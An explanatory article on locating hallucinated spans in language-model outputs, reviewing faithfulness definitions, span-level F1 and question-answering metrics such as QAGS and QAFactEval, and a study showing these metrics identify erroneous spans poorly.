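# Locating hallucinated spans in model outputs, and why question-answering metrics fail to do it

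## What it means to locate an unfaithful span

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is sometimes wrong. Researchers call the wrong content a hallucination. The word covers both statements that conflict with the facts of the world and statements that go beyond the document the model was given. The second fault matters wherever a model works from a given text, for example when it summarises a news article, answers a question from retrieved web pages or writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient.

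Early automatic checks for hallucinations mostly judged a response as a whole. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, a benchmark for hallucination detectors, say such judgements are useful for screening but do not identify where the error is. A checker can be good at judging whether a response contains an error and bad at locating it. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found this in question-answering (QA) based metrics, which generate questions from a summary and answer them from the original article. These metrics often judged a summary correctly but flagged the wrong words in it.

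### Faithful and true

The source is the text that must support an output, such as an article or a set of retrieved passages. The output is the text that a model generates from the source. Suppose the source reads "Dr Amara Osei opened a clinic in Leeds in 2012. It has 40 beds." A model condenses this to "Dr Osei opened a 40-bed clinic in Leeds in 2015." The output merges two sentences, drops a first name and turns "has 40 beds" into "40-bed", all without introducing an error. The only error is "2015", which should be "2012".

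An output is faithful if the source supports everything in it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to spans, which are continuous stretches of text. By their definition, a summary contains a hallucination if it has at least one span that the document does not support. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document do not count as hallucinations.

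A span is faithful if the source supports it, whether or not it is true. Maynez and colleagues used an article that reported the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model's summary added "2016", which was correct but unfaithful. Conversely, if the Leeds clinic opened in 2015 but the source misprints the year as 2012, then "2012" in the output is faithful but false. Many papers use "factually consistent" to mean faithful, which can mislead because the consistency is only with the source. A checker that is given only the source and the output can test faithfulness but not truth.

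Unfaithful content can distort what the source says, which is an intrinsic error, or add something the source does not say, which is an extrinsic error. "2015" is intrinsic because it contradicts "2012". If the output had said that Dr Osei opened the clinic "with a council grant", that would be extrinsic. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with both. An article reports an earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. The summary moves it to central Italy, which is intrinsic, and adds seven deaths, which is extrinsic.

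Whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic can depend on which definition is used. Maynez and colleagues sort errors by where the material came from, so a wrong first name is extrinsic if it appears nowhere in the document. By that rule, "2015" would be extrinsic too. Huang and colleagues instead ask whether the error contradicts the document, as do Alansari and Luqman (2025) in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, which makes "2015" intrinsic.

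### One verdict for the text, or a mark on the words

A whole-text verdict is one score or label for the entire output. The correct label for the Osei output is "unfaithful", but a reader who gets only this label has to check the name, the event, the size of the clinic, the city and the year to find the error. Localisation identifies which part is unfaithful. The localised verdict on the same output is that "2015", characters 44 to 47, lacks support and the rest is supported.

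You can derive a label for a whole text from labels on its tokens (words or pieces of words), but not the reverse. Kamoi and colleagues use the usual strict rule, by which a summary is factual only if every token in it is. A summary with one wrong date therefore gets the same label as a summary with ten wrong facts. A graded score partly fixes this by reflecting how much of the output is wrong. If a checker finds three of four facts supported, the score is 0.75, but it is the same whether the unsupported fact is the year or the city.

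How much the label leaves out depends on how much of the output is wrong, which is often very little. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that when Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered financial questions, on average 2.77% of the tokens in an answer were hallucinated. In the data that Huang and Lane collected, the share of wrong words averages about 4% in answers based on a given passage and 23% in biographies that models wrote without one. In *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*, Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2024) expect errors to become more local as models improve. One summary in their data describes a paraglider's fall correctly except for the place, which it gives as the valley where the rescue team had been training.

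### Entailment checks

Deciding whether the source supports a statement is a separate task, and most methods use an entailment check for it, also called natural language inference (NLI). The check determines whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Usually a trained model does this by choosing among three answers. With the Osei source as the premise, "A clinic in Leeds has 40 beds" is entailed, "Dr Osei opened the clinic in 2015" is a contradiction, and "The clinic has a pharmacy" is neutral, because the source doesn't mention whether it has one. For faithfulness, Cattan and colleagues follow earlier work in merging contradiction and neutral into "not supported".

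An entailment check returns one verdict per hypothesis, so if the hypothesis is the whole output, the verdict applies to the whole text. Locating an unfaithful span requires splitting the output into smaller statements and checking each one.

The evidence for these checks is moderately good. Maynez and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgements of faithfulness and found a rank correlation of 0.431 for entailment, against at most 0.197 for ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap between a summary and a human-written one. Huang and colleagues point out that most training data for entailment models has premises of one or a few sentences, whereas a source can run to pages. They add that the models tend to predict entailment when the two texts share words, which makes errors like "2015" hard to catch, because nearly every other word of the output comes from the source.

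### Precision, recall and F1

To score a detector, researchers compare the text that it marks with the text that human annotators marked. Precision is the share of the detector's marked text that is really wrong. Recall is the share of the wrong text that the detector marked. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only if both are high. *SOPO* (2026), a paper on training span detectors, counts characters, while other work counts words or tokens. The Osei output has 48 characters, including spaces and the full stop, and four of them are wrong. Five possible markings score as follows.

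| Marked text | Characters marked | Wrong characters among them | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2015" | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "in 2015" | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| "in Leeds in 2015" | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| the whole sentence | 48 | 4 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| "clinic" | 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All five detectors would correctly classify the whole text as unfaithful because each marks something in it, though the last would be right only by accident.

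Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute for F1. A detector that marks nothing labels 44 of the 48 characters (92%) correctly but finds no errors. Huang and Lane chose F1 because the large majority of correct words does not dominate it.

F1 can also score verdicts on whole outputs, so a reported F1 means little unless the reader knows which unit was counted. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, distinguish response-level F1 from span-level F1. Smaller units are harder to locate. When Huang and Lane prompted GPT-5-mini to find hallucinations across six kinds of task, it reached an F1 of 0.69 for identifying the right sentences and 0.50 for the right words. The best of the five span detectors in their comparison scored 0.52. These scores are low partly because human annotators disagree about where an error begins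 and ends.

### What location is needed for

The most obvious use of located spans is human review. Krishna, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *GenAudit*, gave people three minutes to find the errors in a summary of a news article. Without help they found 62.2% of the wrong words. With a tool that marked suspect spans, proposed corrections and highlighted the relevant sentences of the article, they found 79.4%. The study used only four people, picked for their skill, and 96 summaries into which the researchers had inserted errors. The results don't separate the effect of the marks from that of the evidence shown beside them.

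Other studies are less encouraging. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 42 professional translators correct machine translations with or without highlights on the likely errors. No type of highlight made editing systematically faster, not even highlights based on what other professionals had changed. Of the translators who worked with highlights, two thirds were slower with them on biomedical texts, and the same proportion were faster on social media posts. Highlights also change what people believe. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more correct ones. In *HoT* (2025), where the highlights showed supporting facts, people checked answers about 15 seconds faster but recognised only about 55% of the wrong answers as wrong.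 Showing reviewers where to look probably does help them, but how much depends on the task and on whether the highlights are right.

Automatic correction depends on knowing where the error is. A program can replace four characters if "2015" is marked as the error, but it has to delete or rewrite the whole sentence if only the sentence is flagged. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deletion with rewriting on 916 answers that a detector had flagged. They split each answer into single claims and checked every claim against the source. One claim said that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source supported only the prison term. Deleting the claim lost both halves, while rewriting it kept the prison term. Across all the answers, rewriting preserved 80.1% of the text and deletion 64.3%, but deletion removed more of the hallucinations. The check against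 the source was the weak point, because 1,549 of the 2,584 flagged claims that the researchers could compare with human marks contained no marked error. Much of the repair was therefore applied to sound text.

Developers can use the location and type of a model's errors to diagnose it. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark the unfaithful spans in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles and label each span intrinsic (misrepresenting the article) or extrinsic (adding something that isn't in it). The summaries came from four models and the BBC's own journalists. Judged as whole texts, the journalists' summaries were no better than the models': 76.9% contained unfaithful content, against 73.1% to 79.3% for the models. The span labels revealed a difference, because only 7.4% of the journalists' summaries had an intrinsic error, against 16.9% to 19.9% for the models. The journalists mostly added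 things they knew, while the models more often garbled what was in the article. These models are old, but anyone with marked spans from newer ones can make the same comparison.

Knowing where an error is also gives a finer signal for training. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a reward for each answer, and training makes well-rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is one number for the whole answer, a wrong date also lowers the probability of every correct word around it. An answer with a few bad tokens can then receive the same penalty as one that is wrong throughout, and the model may learn to avoid errors by saying less. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) therefore instructed annotators to mark each erroneous span and keep it as short as possible. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025),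 CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues had people mark the spans they disliked and trained a model on rewrites of just those spans. This worked better than the standard method of having people rank two whole responses.

Li and colleagues trained a model by penalising only the wrong tokens in an answer and giving the supported factual tokens a balancing reward. On RAGTruth, a collection of tasks with source texts, 98.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers were free of hallucinations after this training, against 89.8% after training with a single yes-or-no reward per answer, and the answers kept more of their information. The method worked much less well when the marking was imprecise. On a financial benchmark, extending the penalty from the exact wrong tokens to the whole claim around them lowered a combined score for faithfulness and information from 53.6 to 38.6. Deliberately leaving a fifth of the wrong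 tokens unpenalised lowered the score to 48.7, and marking a fifth of the correct tokens as wrong lowered it to 33.2.

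## How a question-answering metric scores a text

Question-answering metrics check an output one detail at a time, so they seem well suited to locating errors. They are based on the idea that a question about a faithful output should get the same answer from the source as from the output. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, trace the method to human evaluation, in which one person wrote questions about an article and another tried to answer them from a summary. FEQA uses trained models for both jobs and reverses the test, generating questions from the summary and answering them from the article.

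### The five steps

Kamoi and colleagues describe the procedure that most of these metrics share.

1. **Select candidate spans.** A parser extracts the noun phrases and names in the output. From the Osei output it takes "Dr Osei", "a 40-bed clinic", "Leeds" and "2015".
2. **Generate questions.** A trained model receives the output and one candidate span, and writes a question that the span should answer.
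3. **Filter the questions.** A second model answers each question from the output. If its answer is not the candidate span, the metric drops the question.
4. **Answer from the source.** The second model answers the remaining questions again, this time from the source.
5. **Compare the answers.** A similarity function scores each answer from the source against the candidate span.

The filter removes badly written questions. If the generator wrote "How many beds does the clinic have?" for the span "Leeds", the answer from the output would be "40", not "Leeds", so the filter would remove the question. The filter does not test faithfulness, so the question about "2015" passes because the output gives that year. The metric does not check spans whose questions are all removed, or words such as "opened" that never become candidates.

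With ideal questions and answers, the Osei output scores as follows.

| Candidate span | Question | Answer from the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Osei | Who opened a clinic in Leeds? | Dr Amara Osei | 1 |
| a 40-bed clinic | What did Dr Osei open in Leeds? | a clinic with 40 beds | 1 |
| Leeds | Where did Dr Osei open a clinic? | Leeds | 1 |
| 2015 | When did Dr Osei open a clinic in Leeds? | 2012 | 0 |

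The mean is 0.75, and the one score of 0 marks the date as the suspected error. These questions are ideal partly because none of them contains "2015", whereas real question generators often copy a wrong detail into a question about something else.

### The score as a formula

Kamoi and colleagues write the whole-text score as an average:

y = (1 / |span(S)|) × Σ sim(A(qᵢ, D), aᵢ)

S is the output, D is the source, and span(S) is the set of candidate spans, which has |span(S)| members. The i-th span is aᵢ, and qᵢ is the question generated for it. A(qᵢ, D) is the answer that the answering model A finds in the source. The function sim measures how similar that answer is to aᵢ, and Σ adds up the similarities for all the spans. In the Osei example, y = (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75.

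Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, start from a more general expression. Their metric, QAGS, approximates

E [ D( p(A | Q, X), p(A | Q, Y) ) ], with Q drawn from p(Q | Y)

Here X is the source, Y is the output, Q is a question and A is an answer. p(Q | Y) is the probability of each possible question about the output. p(A | Q, X) is the probability of each possible answer to a question when a model is given the source, and p(A | Q, Y) is the same probability when it is given the output. D, which earlier stood for the source, is now a function that measures how similar these two sets of probabilities are. E is the expected value, the average over all questions weighted by their probability. The expression reaches its maximum if the output contains only information from the source and every question gets the same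 answer from both, so a perfect copy of the source would score highest.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, because there are too many possible questions. QAGS generates 100 questions from ten candidate spans, filters them and keeps the 20 most probable. It then compares only the most likely answer from each text. QAGS therefore averages over questions, whereas the first formula averages over spans. If two of five questions on the Osei output were about the date, the score would be 0.6 instead of 0.75.

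### Five versions of the method

FEQA and QAGS date from 2020. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) adapted the method to chatbots that draw on a given text. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added questions generated from the source. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared many combinations of components and kept the best.

The table shows how the five metrics differ. BART, T5, BERT, ALBERT and ELECTRA are language models, all small by today's standards. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and version 2.0 includes questions that the paragraph does not answer. NewsQA has questions about CNN articles, and QA2D pairs statements with matching questions.

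| Metric | Question generator | Answerer | Comparison of answers | If the source has no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA | BART trained on QA2D | BERT trained on SQuAD | word F1 | counts as a wrong answer |
| QAGS | BART trained on NewsQA | BERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 | word F1 | no shared words, so 0 |
| Q² | T5 trained on SQuAD 1.1 | ALBERT trained on SQuAD 2.0 | entailment check, with word F1 for neutral cases | 0 |
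| QuestEval | T5 trained on SQuAD 2.0 and NewsQA | T5 trained on the same data | word F1 | answerer returns "unanswerable", so 0 |
| QAFactEval | BART trained on QA2D | ELECTRA | LERC, a model trained on human ratings of answers | 0 |

Word F1 computes F1 from the words that two answers share. It is 0 for "2015" and "2012", as it should be, but it also penalises harmless differences. "Dr Osei" and "Dr Amara Osei" score 0.8. An answerer that can only copy a stretch of the source would return "a clinic" instead of "a 40-bed clinic", which scores 0.67 if articles don't count. The Osei output would then get 0.62 overall, although it is no less faithful than before.

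Q² checks entailment to avoid some of these penalties. The question followed by the source's answer is the premise, and the question followed by the candidate span is the hypothesis. This lets "Los Angeles" match "LA". The version of QuestEval that Kamoi and colleagues tested instead averages word overlap with a measure of similarity in meaning and the answerer's estimate of how likely the question is to have an answer.

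The treatment of unanswerable questions matters because an answerer that has to answer may return the wrong detail and make it look right. Durmus and colleagues give the example of a summary according to which the world's oldest person "died on March 5, 1898". The article gives that date as her birthday. Asked when she died, a model that must pick a date from the article could return the same one, and the two answers would match. Fabbri and colleagues found that scoring unanswerable questions as 0 raised the accuracy of their metric from 72.1% to 77.5%. (This is balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on faithful texts and the accuracy on unfaithful ones, so guessing gives 50%.)

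In their other comparisons, changing the question generator lowered accuracy to as little as 67.0%, and requiring answers to match exactly lowered it to 68.4%. Changing the answerer made little difference, with every version between 75.7% and 77.5%. Wang and colleagues had similarly found that better answering models did not make QAGS agree better with people. The best question generator wrote longer questions than the others, about 17 tokens against 10, and copied most of the words in them from the summary.

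Unlike the other four, QuestEval also generates questions from the source, checks whether the output answers them, and gives more weight to questions that a summary ought to cover. The final score is the harmonic mean of the score on these questions and the score on questions generated from the summary. A source question about Dr Osei's first name would lower the score because the output leaves out "Amara", even though the omission is not unfaithful. Scialom and colleagues' own results suggest that the source questions make the metric a worse measure of faithfulness. The correlation with human ratings of consistency was 46.5 (out of 100) for the summary questions alone and 42.0 for the full metric.

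### The QAGS results

Wang and colleagues tested QAGS on model-written summaries of articles from two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Models trained on CNN/DailyMail copy much of their wording from the article, while models trained on XSum compress a whole BBC article into one sentence and paraphrase more. Three crowd workers judged whether each sentence of a summary was faithful, and the summary's human score was the share of sentences judged faithful.

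On CNN/DailyMail, QAGS had a Pearson correlation of 54.5 with the human scores, where 100 would be a perfect correlation. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, had 17.7. On XSum, QAGS had 17.5 and ROUGE-2 had 9.0. This was a large advance in 2020, but QAGS still accounted for only about 30% of the variation in human scores on CNN/DailyMail and 3% on XSum (the square of each correlation). The crowd workers often disagreed with one another, especially on XSum, which limited how well any metric could do.

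The advantage shrank on other data. When Scialom and colleagues ran their own implementation of QAGS on a different set of rated CNN/DailyMail summaries, its correlation with consistency was 20.4, compared with 18.1 for ROUGE-1, which used eleven human-written summaries as references. Other methods also outperformed QAGS on its original data. Fabbri and colleagues measured a correlation of 68 for QAFactEval on the CNN/DailyMail judgements, and 73 for BARTScore, which uses the probability that a summarisation model assigns to the summary rather than questions.

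### The claim that the answers locate the error

Wang and colleagues presented QAGS as more than a score, writing that its questions and answers "indicate which tokens of a summary are inconsistent and why". In the Osei example, "2015" would score 0, marking it as the inconsistent token, and the source's answer, "2012", would show what is wrong and supply the correction.

The design makes the claim plausible. An entailment check on a sentence gives one result for the whole sentence, whereas a question-answering metric scores each name and noun phrase separately before averaging the scores. Many errors in summaries are wrong names, places and dates, which these questions target. In their 2021 survey, Huang and colleagues likewise called these metrics more interpretable than entailment checks because they work on individual entities. Other researchers later used them to correct errors.

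The evidence for the claim was a set of worked examples. In one, an article reported that Usman Khan had stabbed people at Fishmongers' Hall in London, but a summary named the attacker as Faisal Khan and put the attack in a Cambridge University building. QAGS generated questions about the attacker's name and the place, and the answers from the two texts differed, which exposed both errors. In a second example, QAGS generated a question about where mummified ibises had been found. The answer was "six separate catacombs" from the article and "ancient Egypt" from the summary. Both answers were right, but they shared no words, so QAGS treated them as inconsistent.

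Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions by hand, along with the answers from both texts. In 32.5% of cases, the article seemed to contain the answer but the model got it wrong. In another 8%, both answers were right but worded too differently for F1 to match them. Durmus and colleagues checked 100 of FEQA's questions and found that the answering model behaved correctly on 78. A low score for a span can therefore mean that the span is wrong, that the model misread the source, or that the comparison failed.

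A whole-text score can be reliable despite many such mistakes, because some of them cancel out in the average. QAGS's correlation on CNN/DailyMail rose from 41.6 with five questions per summary to 54.5 with 20 and 57.9 with 50. A judgment about a single span may depend on just one question, which leaves nothing to average. Good whole-text scores were therefore weak evidence for the claim about tokens, and the first systematic test of that claim, by Kamoi and colleagues in 2022, produced evidence against it.

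### How reliable whole-text scores are

By 2022 the best question-answering metrics were about as good as the best entailment checks. *TRUE* (2022) compared twelve metrics on summaries, chatbot replies and other texts that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent. It measured how often a metric scores a randomly chosen consistent text higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so guessing would score 50%. A version of Q² rebuilt with a much larger model averaged 80.7%, compared with 81.5% for an entailment model of the same size and 71.4% for QuestEval. Averaging Q² with two entailment methods gave 86.0%, which suggests that the methods make different mistakes.

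Because the metric averages span scores, one error barely lowers the score of a long text. If an output has 20 candidate spans and one is wrong, it scores 0.95 even if the metric judges every span correctly. A faithful output can score less than that if the answerer misreads the source once or twice. *TRUE* found that Q² gave a high score to a mostly correct summary with one subtle error because most of its questions got matching answers. Taking the lowest span score instead of the mean would catch more such errors, but it would also reject more faithful texts.

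Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested whether scores respond to errors or to superficial features. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from features such as word overlap, and called a summary hard if the classifier was confidently wrong about it. All six metrics they tested did worse on hard summaries, and QuestEval was among those that did much worse. They then compared scores before and after people corrected the errors in summaries with minimal edits, and QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve. Averaging may partly explain this, since correcting one detail among many moves the mean only slightly.

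Newer metrics had other weaknesses. Ramprasad and Wallace added phrases with no factual content, such as "the document discusses", to the ends of summaries. This raised the scores from several trained models by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting real errors did. Adding a sentence stating that the summary matched the document raised one score from 0.33 to 0.76. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, found that rewording a summary of a long document without changing its meaning also shifts its score.

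The most robust method Ramprasad and Wallace tested was asking GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, for a score. But the model sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it scored the unsupported but true summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases. With ordinary sources, it scored the unsupported summary higher in only 0.2% of cases.

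Two checkers with similar accuracy can disagree about which texts are wrong. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers, none of them based on question answering, on 14 datasets. The best two, GPT-4-turbo and a smaller specialised model, had balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. On five of the datasets, they both flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. The checkers also misjudged how often a system makes errors. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unfaithful summaries by up to 29.8 percentage points. When used to compare pairs of systems, the two checkers were wrong in 26% and 20% of cases about whether the difference was significant, though they never ranked a significantly worse system as significantly better.

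All five checkers relied on word overlap. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that closely copied the source's wording and tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily.

Some recent judges do better, but their quality varies. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1's scores for 50 answers correlated above 0.77 with those of two human experts, while the experts' scores correlated at 0.96 with each other. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on single sentences from summaries. Qwen3-32B, an open model, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B disagreed on up to 29%.

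Godbole and Jia advise checking such a score by hand on one's own kind of text before using it. A small labelled sample can also help set the threshold below which a text counts as unfaithful. On answers to web search questions, choosing the threshold so that one system's predicted error rate matched the rate found by humans cut the average error in the other systems' estimated rates from 14.4 percentage points to 3.4. The final check should use examples that played no part in the tuning. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) refined the instructions for a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, until its labels matched the researchers' own more closely. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.56 on the examples used for tuning and 0.35 on new ones. Kimi, another model, scored 0.71 on both.

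## The test of whether question-answering metrics find error spans

A QA-based metric computes its whole-text score from the scores of individual spans, so a metric that scores whole texts accurately should also score spans accurately. Kamoi and colleagues tested this hypothesis on QuestEval and QAFactEval, the two metrics with the best whole-text results at the time. They used only the QuestEval questions that were generated from the summary.

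The hypothesis could still fail. A metric could correctly rate the Osei output as unfaithful while giving "Leeds" a low score and "2015" a high one. A reader who relied on those span scores would check the city and miss the error in the date.

### Three sets of marked summaries

The test needs summaries in which people have marked which words are wrong. Kamoi and colleagues knew of only two datasets with these annotations for the strongest summarisation models of the time.

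The test's first dataset comes from *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), which collected it to learn what errors summarisers make and so train better ones. BART and PEGASUS each summarised 150 articles from XSum and 150 from CNN/DailyMail, giving 600 summaries. Two experienced annotators read each article with both summaries and marked three kinds of span: intrinsic errors, extrinsic errors and "world knowledge", meaning content that is missing from the article but confirmed by Wikipedia. In one BART summary, which mentioned "Manchester United captain Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City", they marked the opponent as an extrinsic error and "Wayne" as world knowledge. The test counts both as unfaithful.

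The second dataset, GD21, contains only XSum summaries generated by BART. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) marked the errors themselves and found that 60% were extrinsic.

Kamoi and colleagues divided each dataset into equal parts, one for setting thresholds and one for testing. The test sets had the following make-up.

| | GD21 | CLIFF, CNN/DailyMail | CLIFF, XSum |
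|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 46 | 150 | 150 |
| Share of summaries that are unfaithful | 52.2% | 15.3% | 70.7% |
| Noun phrases and names per summary | 7.9 | 15.3 | 5.4 |
| Share of these spans that are unfaithful | 9.9% | 1.9% | 28.1% |

GD21 and the XSum part of CLIFF both consist of summaries of BBC articles, but the share of unfaithful spans is almost three times as high in CLIFF. Kamoi and colleagues attribute this to differences in the annotation and in the models. The models probably account for little of the gap, since CLIFF adds PEGASUS, which made fewer errors than BART. What counts as an error evidently depends a good deal on the annotators and the rules they follow.

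Human annotators marked tokens, but the metrics score spans, so the researchers converted the token marks into span labels. They counted a noun phrase or name as unfaithful if it contained at least one marked token. If an annotator had marked only "40" in "a 40-bed clinic", the whole phrase would count as unfaithful. They counted a summary as unfaithful if it contained any marked token, even one outside these spans.

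The metrics return graded scores, so the researchers needed a threshold below which a score means "unfaithful". For each metric and dataset, they chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the validation split. They did this separately for summaries and for spans, so a poor result on spans can't be blamed on a threshold that suits only whole summaries. The F1 for spans counts spans rather than characters.

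### Two methods for comparison

The exact-match baseline checks whether each noun, name, number, adjective and pronoun in a summary appears in the source, and flags those that do not. It labels a span unfaithful if the span contains a flagged word. Its score for the whole summary is the share of checked words that appear in the source.

On the Osei output, the baseline would look up "Dr", "Osei", "40", "bed", "clinic", "Leeds" and "2015". It would correctly flag "2015". If it matches only whole words, it would also flag "bed", because the source has "beds", and so mark "a 40-bed clinic" as unfaithful. One of the two flagged spans would then be correct and no error would be missed, giving an F1 of 0.67.

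This method is trivial because it ignores meaning. It flags correct paraphrases and misses any error made up of words that appear in the source. Goyal and Durrett give the example of a summary that placed two Delaware boys "in critical condition at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The article mentions the islands, so a word search would not flag the location. A metric that uses two trained language models, one to generate questions and one to answer them, should do better.

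The other comparison was with dependency-arc entailment (DAE), in which a trained model checks each grammatical link between two words of the summary against the source. Kamoi and colleagues used a version trained on human-marked XSum summaries, none of which were in the test sets. This training helps on XSum but carries over poorly to other data. Goyal and Durrett measured balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%. DAE trained on such marks reached 78.7% on XSum, but the best of their models trained this way reached only 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail.

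### Spans against whole texts

The span F1 scores below cover only the noun phrases and names that both QA-based metrics evaluated. This favours the metrics, because it excludes every span for which either one had no usable question.

| Method | GD21 | CLIFF, CNN/DailyMail | CLIFF, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
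| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Exact match and DAE each beat both QA-based metrics on all three sets. Eleven of these twelve differences are statistically significant, all but the one between QAFactEval and exact match on GD21, the smallest set. Exact match also significantly beat DAE on CNN/DailyMail, as one might expect given DAE's training.

The scores look even worse when compared with a method that flags every span. That method would have a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of spans that are unfaithful. Based on the shares in the full test sets, its F1 would be about 0.18 on GD21, 0.04 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.44 on XSum. QuestEval's F1 is only 0.01 or 0.02 higher, and QAFactEval's is 0.03 to 0.09 higher. These gaps are approximate because the shares may differ somewhat among the spans that both metrics evaluated.

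Kamoi and colleagues tried the full range of thresholds and found none at which either metric had high precision. This is partly because many spans have identical scores. QAFactEval gives 0 to every span whose question has no answer in the source, so if some of those spans are faithful and others are not, no threshold can separate them.

The whole-text results were quite different. Their F1 scores can't be compared directly with the span scores, because unfaithful summaries are much more common than unfaithful spans, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. On GD21, flagging every summary as unfaithful would score about 0.69. The methods can still be compared with each other at each level. On whole texts, both QA-based metrics did substantially better than exact match and DAE on GD21, and all four methods were similar on CNN/DailyMail. At finding spans, the QA-based metrics were clearly behind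 on both sets. DAE's results were more consistent across the two levels.

The XSum part of CLIFF is weaker evidence because the QA-based metrics trailed there on whole texts as well as on spans. It shows that they locate errors badly, but not that they can do so while judging whole texts well. The case against the hypothesis therefore depends on the other two datasets.

### Errors outside the metrics' reach

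The test was also lenient in scoring the metrics only on noun phrases and names. The metrics never generate a question whose answer is a verb or a preposition. Across the three test sets, about 26% of the unfaithful tokens lie outside noun phrases and names (28.9% in GD21, 24.5% in the CNN/DailyMail part of CLIFF and 27.6% in the XSum part).

That figure probably overstates how many errors the metrics miss. Of the unfaithful tokens outside these spans, 25% to 31% are prepositions and similar words, and 13% to 21% are punctuation marks. A comma is rarely an error by itself, but it gets marked when the annotator marks the whole phrase around it, and the metric may still catch the noun in that phrase. If someone marked "in 2015" in the Osei output, for example, "in" would count as an ignored token even though the error is in the year. Ignoring verbs is more serious because a wrong verb can reverse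 what a sentence means. Verbs make up about 24% of the ignored tokens, or 6% to 7% of all unfaithful tokens. One GD21 summary attributed floods that shut a theme park in Derbyshire to bad weather. The words marked as unfaithful included the verbs "have caused" and "forcing", which neither metric could test as answers.

The filter for badly written questions causes the second blind spot. In QAFactEval, it removes about 30% of the noun phrases and names. QuestEval loses fewer than 5%, because it often generates several questions for a span and at least one usually passes the filter.

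Kamoi and colleagues treated the dropped spans as faithful because the metric had not flagged them. In the Osei example, if the filter removed the question about "2015" and the other three spans scored 1, the output would get a perfect score even though its only error was never checked.

Better question generation could shrink this second gap, so the researchers also ran the comparison on only the spans that both metrics evaluated. The scores were higher than those for all spans but, as the table shows, still lower than the word search's. Most of the failure must therefore come from the questions that pass the filter and the answers to them.

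### How much weight the result can bear

The test sets contain few errors. Multiplying out the shares gives roughly 36 unfaithful spans in GD21, 44 in the CNN/DailyMail part of CLIFF and 228 in the XSum part. GD21 and the CNN/DailyMail part have only 24 and 23 unfaithful summaries, and a handful of different decisions could noticeably change the F1 on CNN/DailyMail. These are the two sets on which good whole-text results went with bad span results, so the evidence for that contrast is weaker than the evidence that the metrics locate errors poorly. Still, QuestEval came last and QAFactEval second to last on spans in all three sets, and chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent order, especially since different people marked GD21 and CLIFF and found errors at very different rates.

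All the summaries are in English, cover news articles, and come from models that predate today's large language models. Kamoi and colleagues expect the problem to persist with newer summarisers and in other languages, but are less sure about dialogue and stories, where the kinds of error may differ.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment on the outputs of recent models. The closest study, *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024), tested GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, on summarising everyday conversations. Two hired linguists marked the unsupported spans, and about 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one. The errors were often subtler than those in the news sets. Roughly 38% of the errors in the two models' summaries were plausible guesses from circumstantial evidence, as when GPT-4 called a boy the speakers'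 son although neither had said so.

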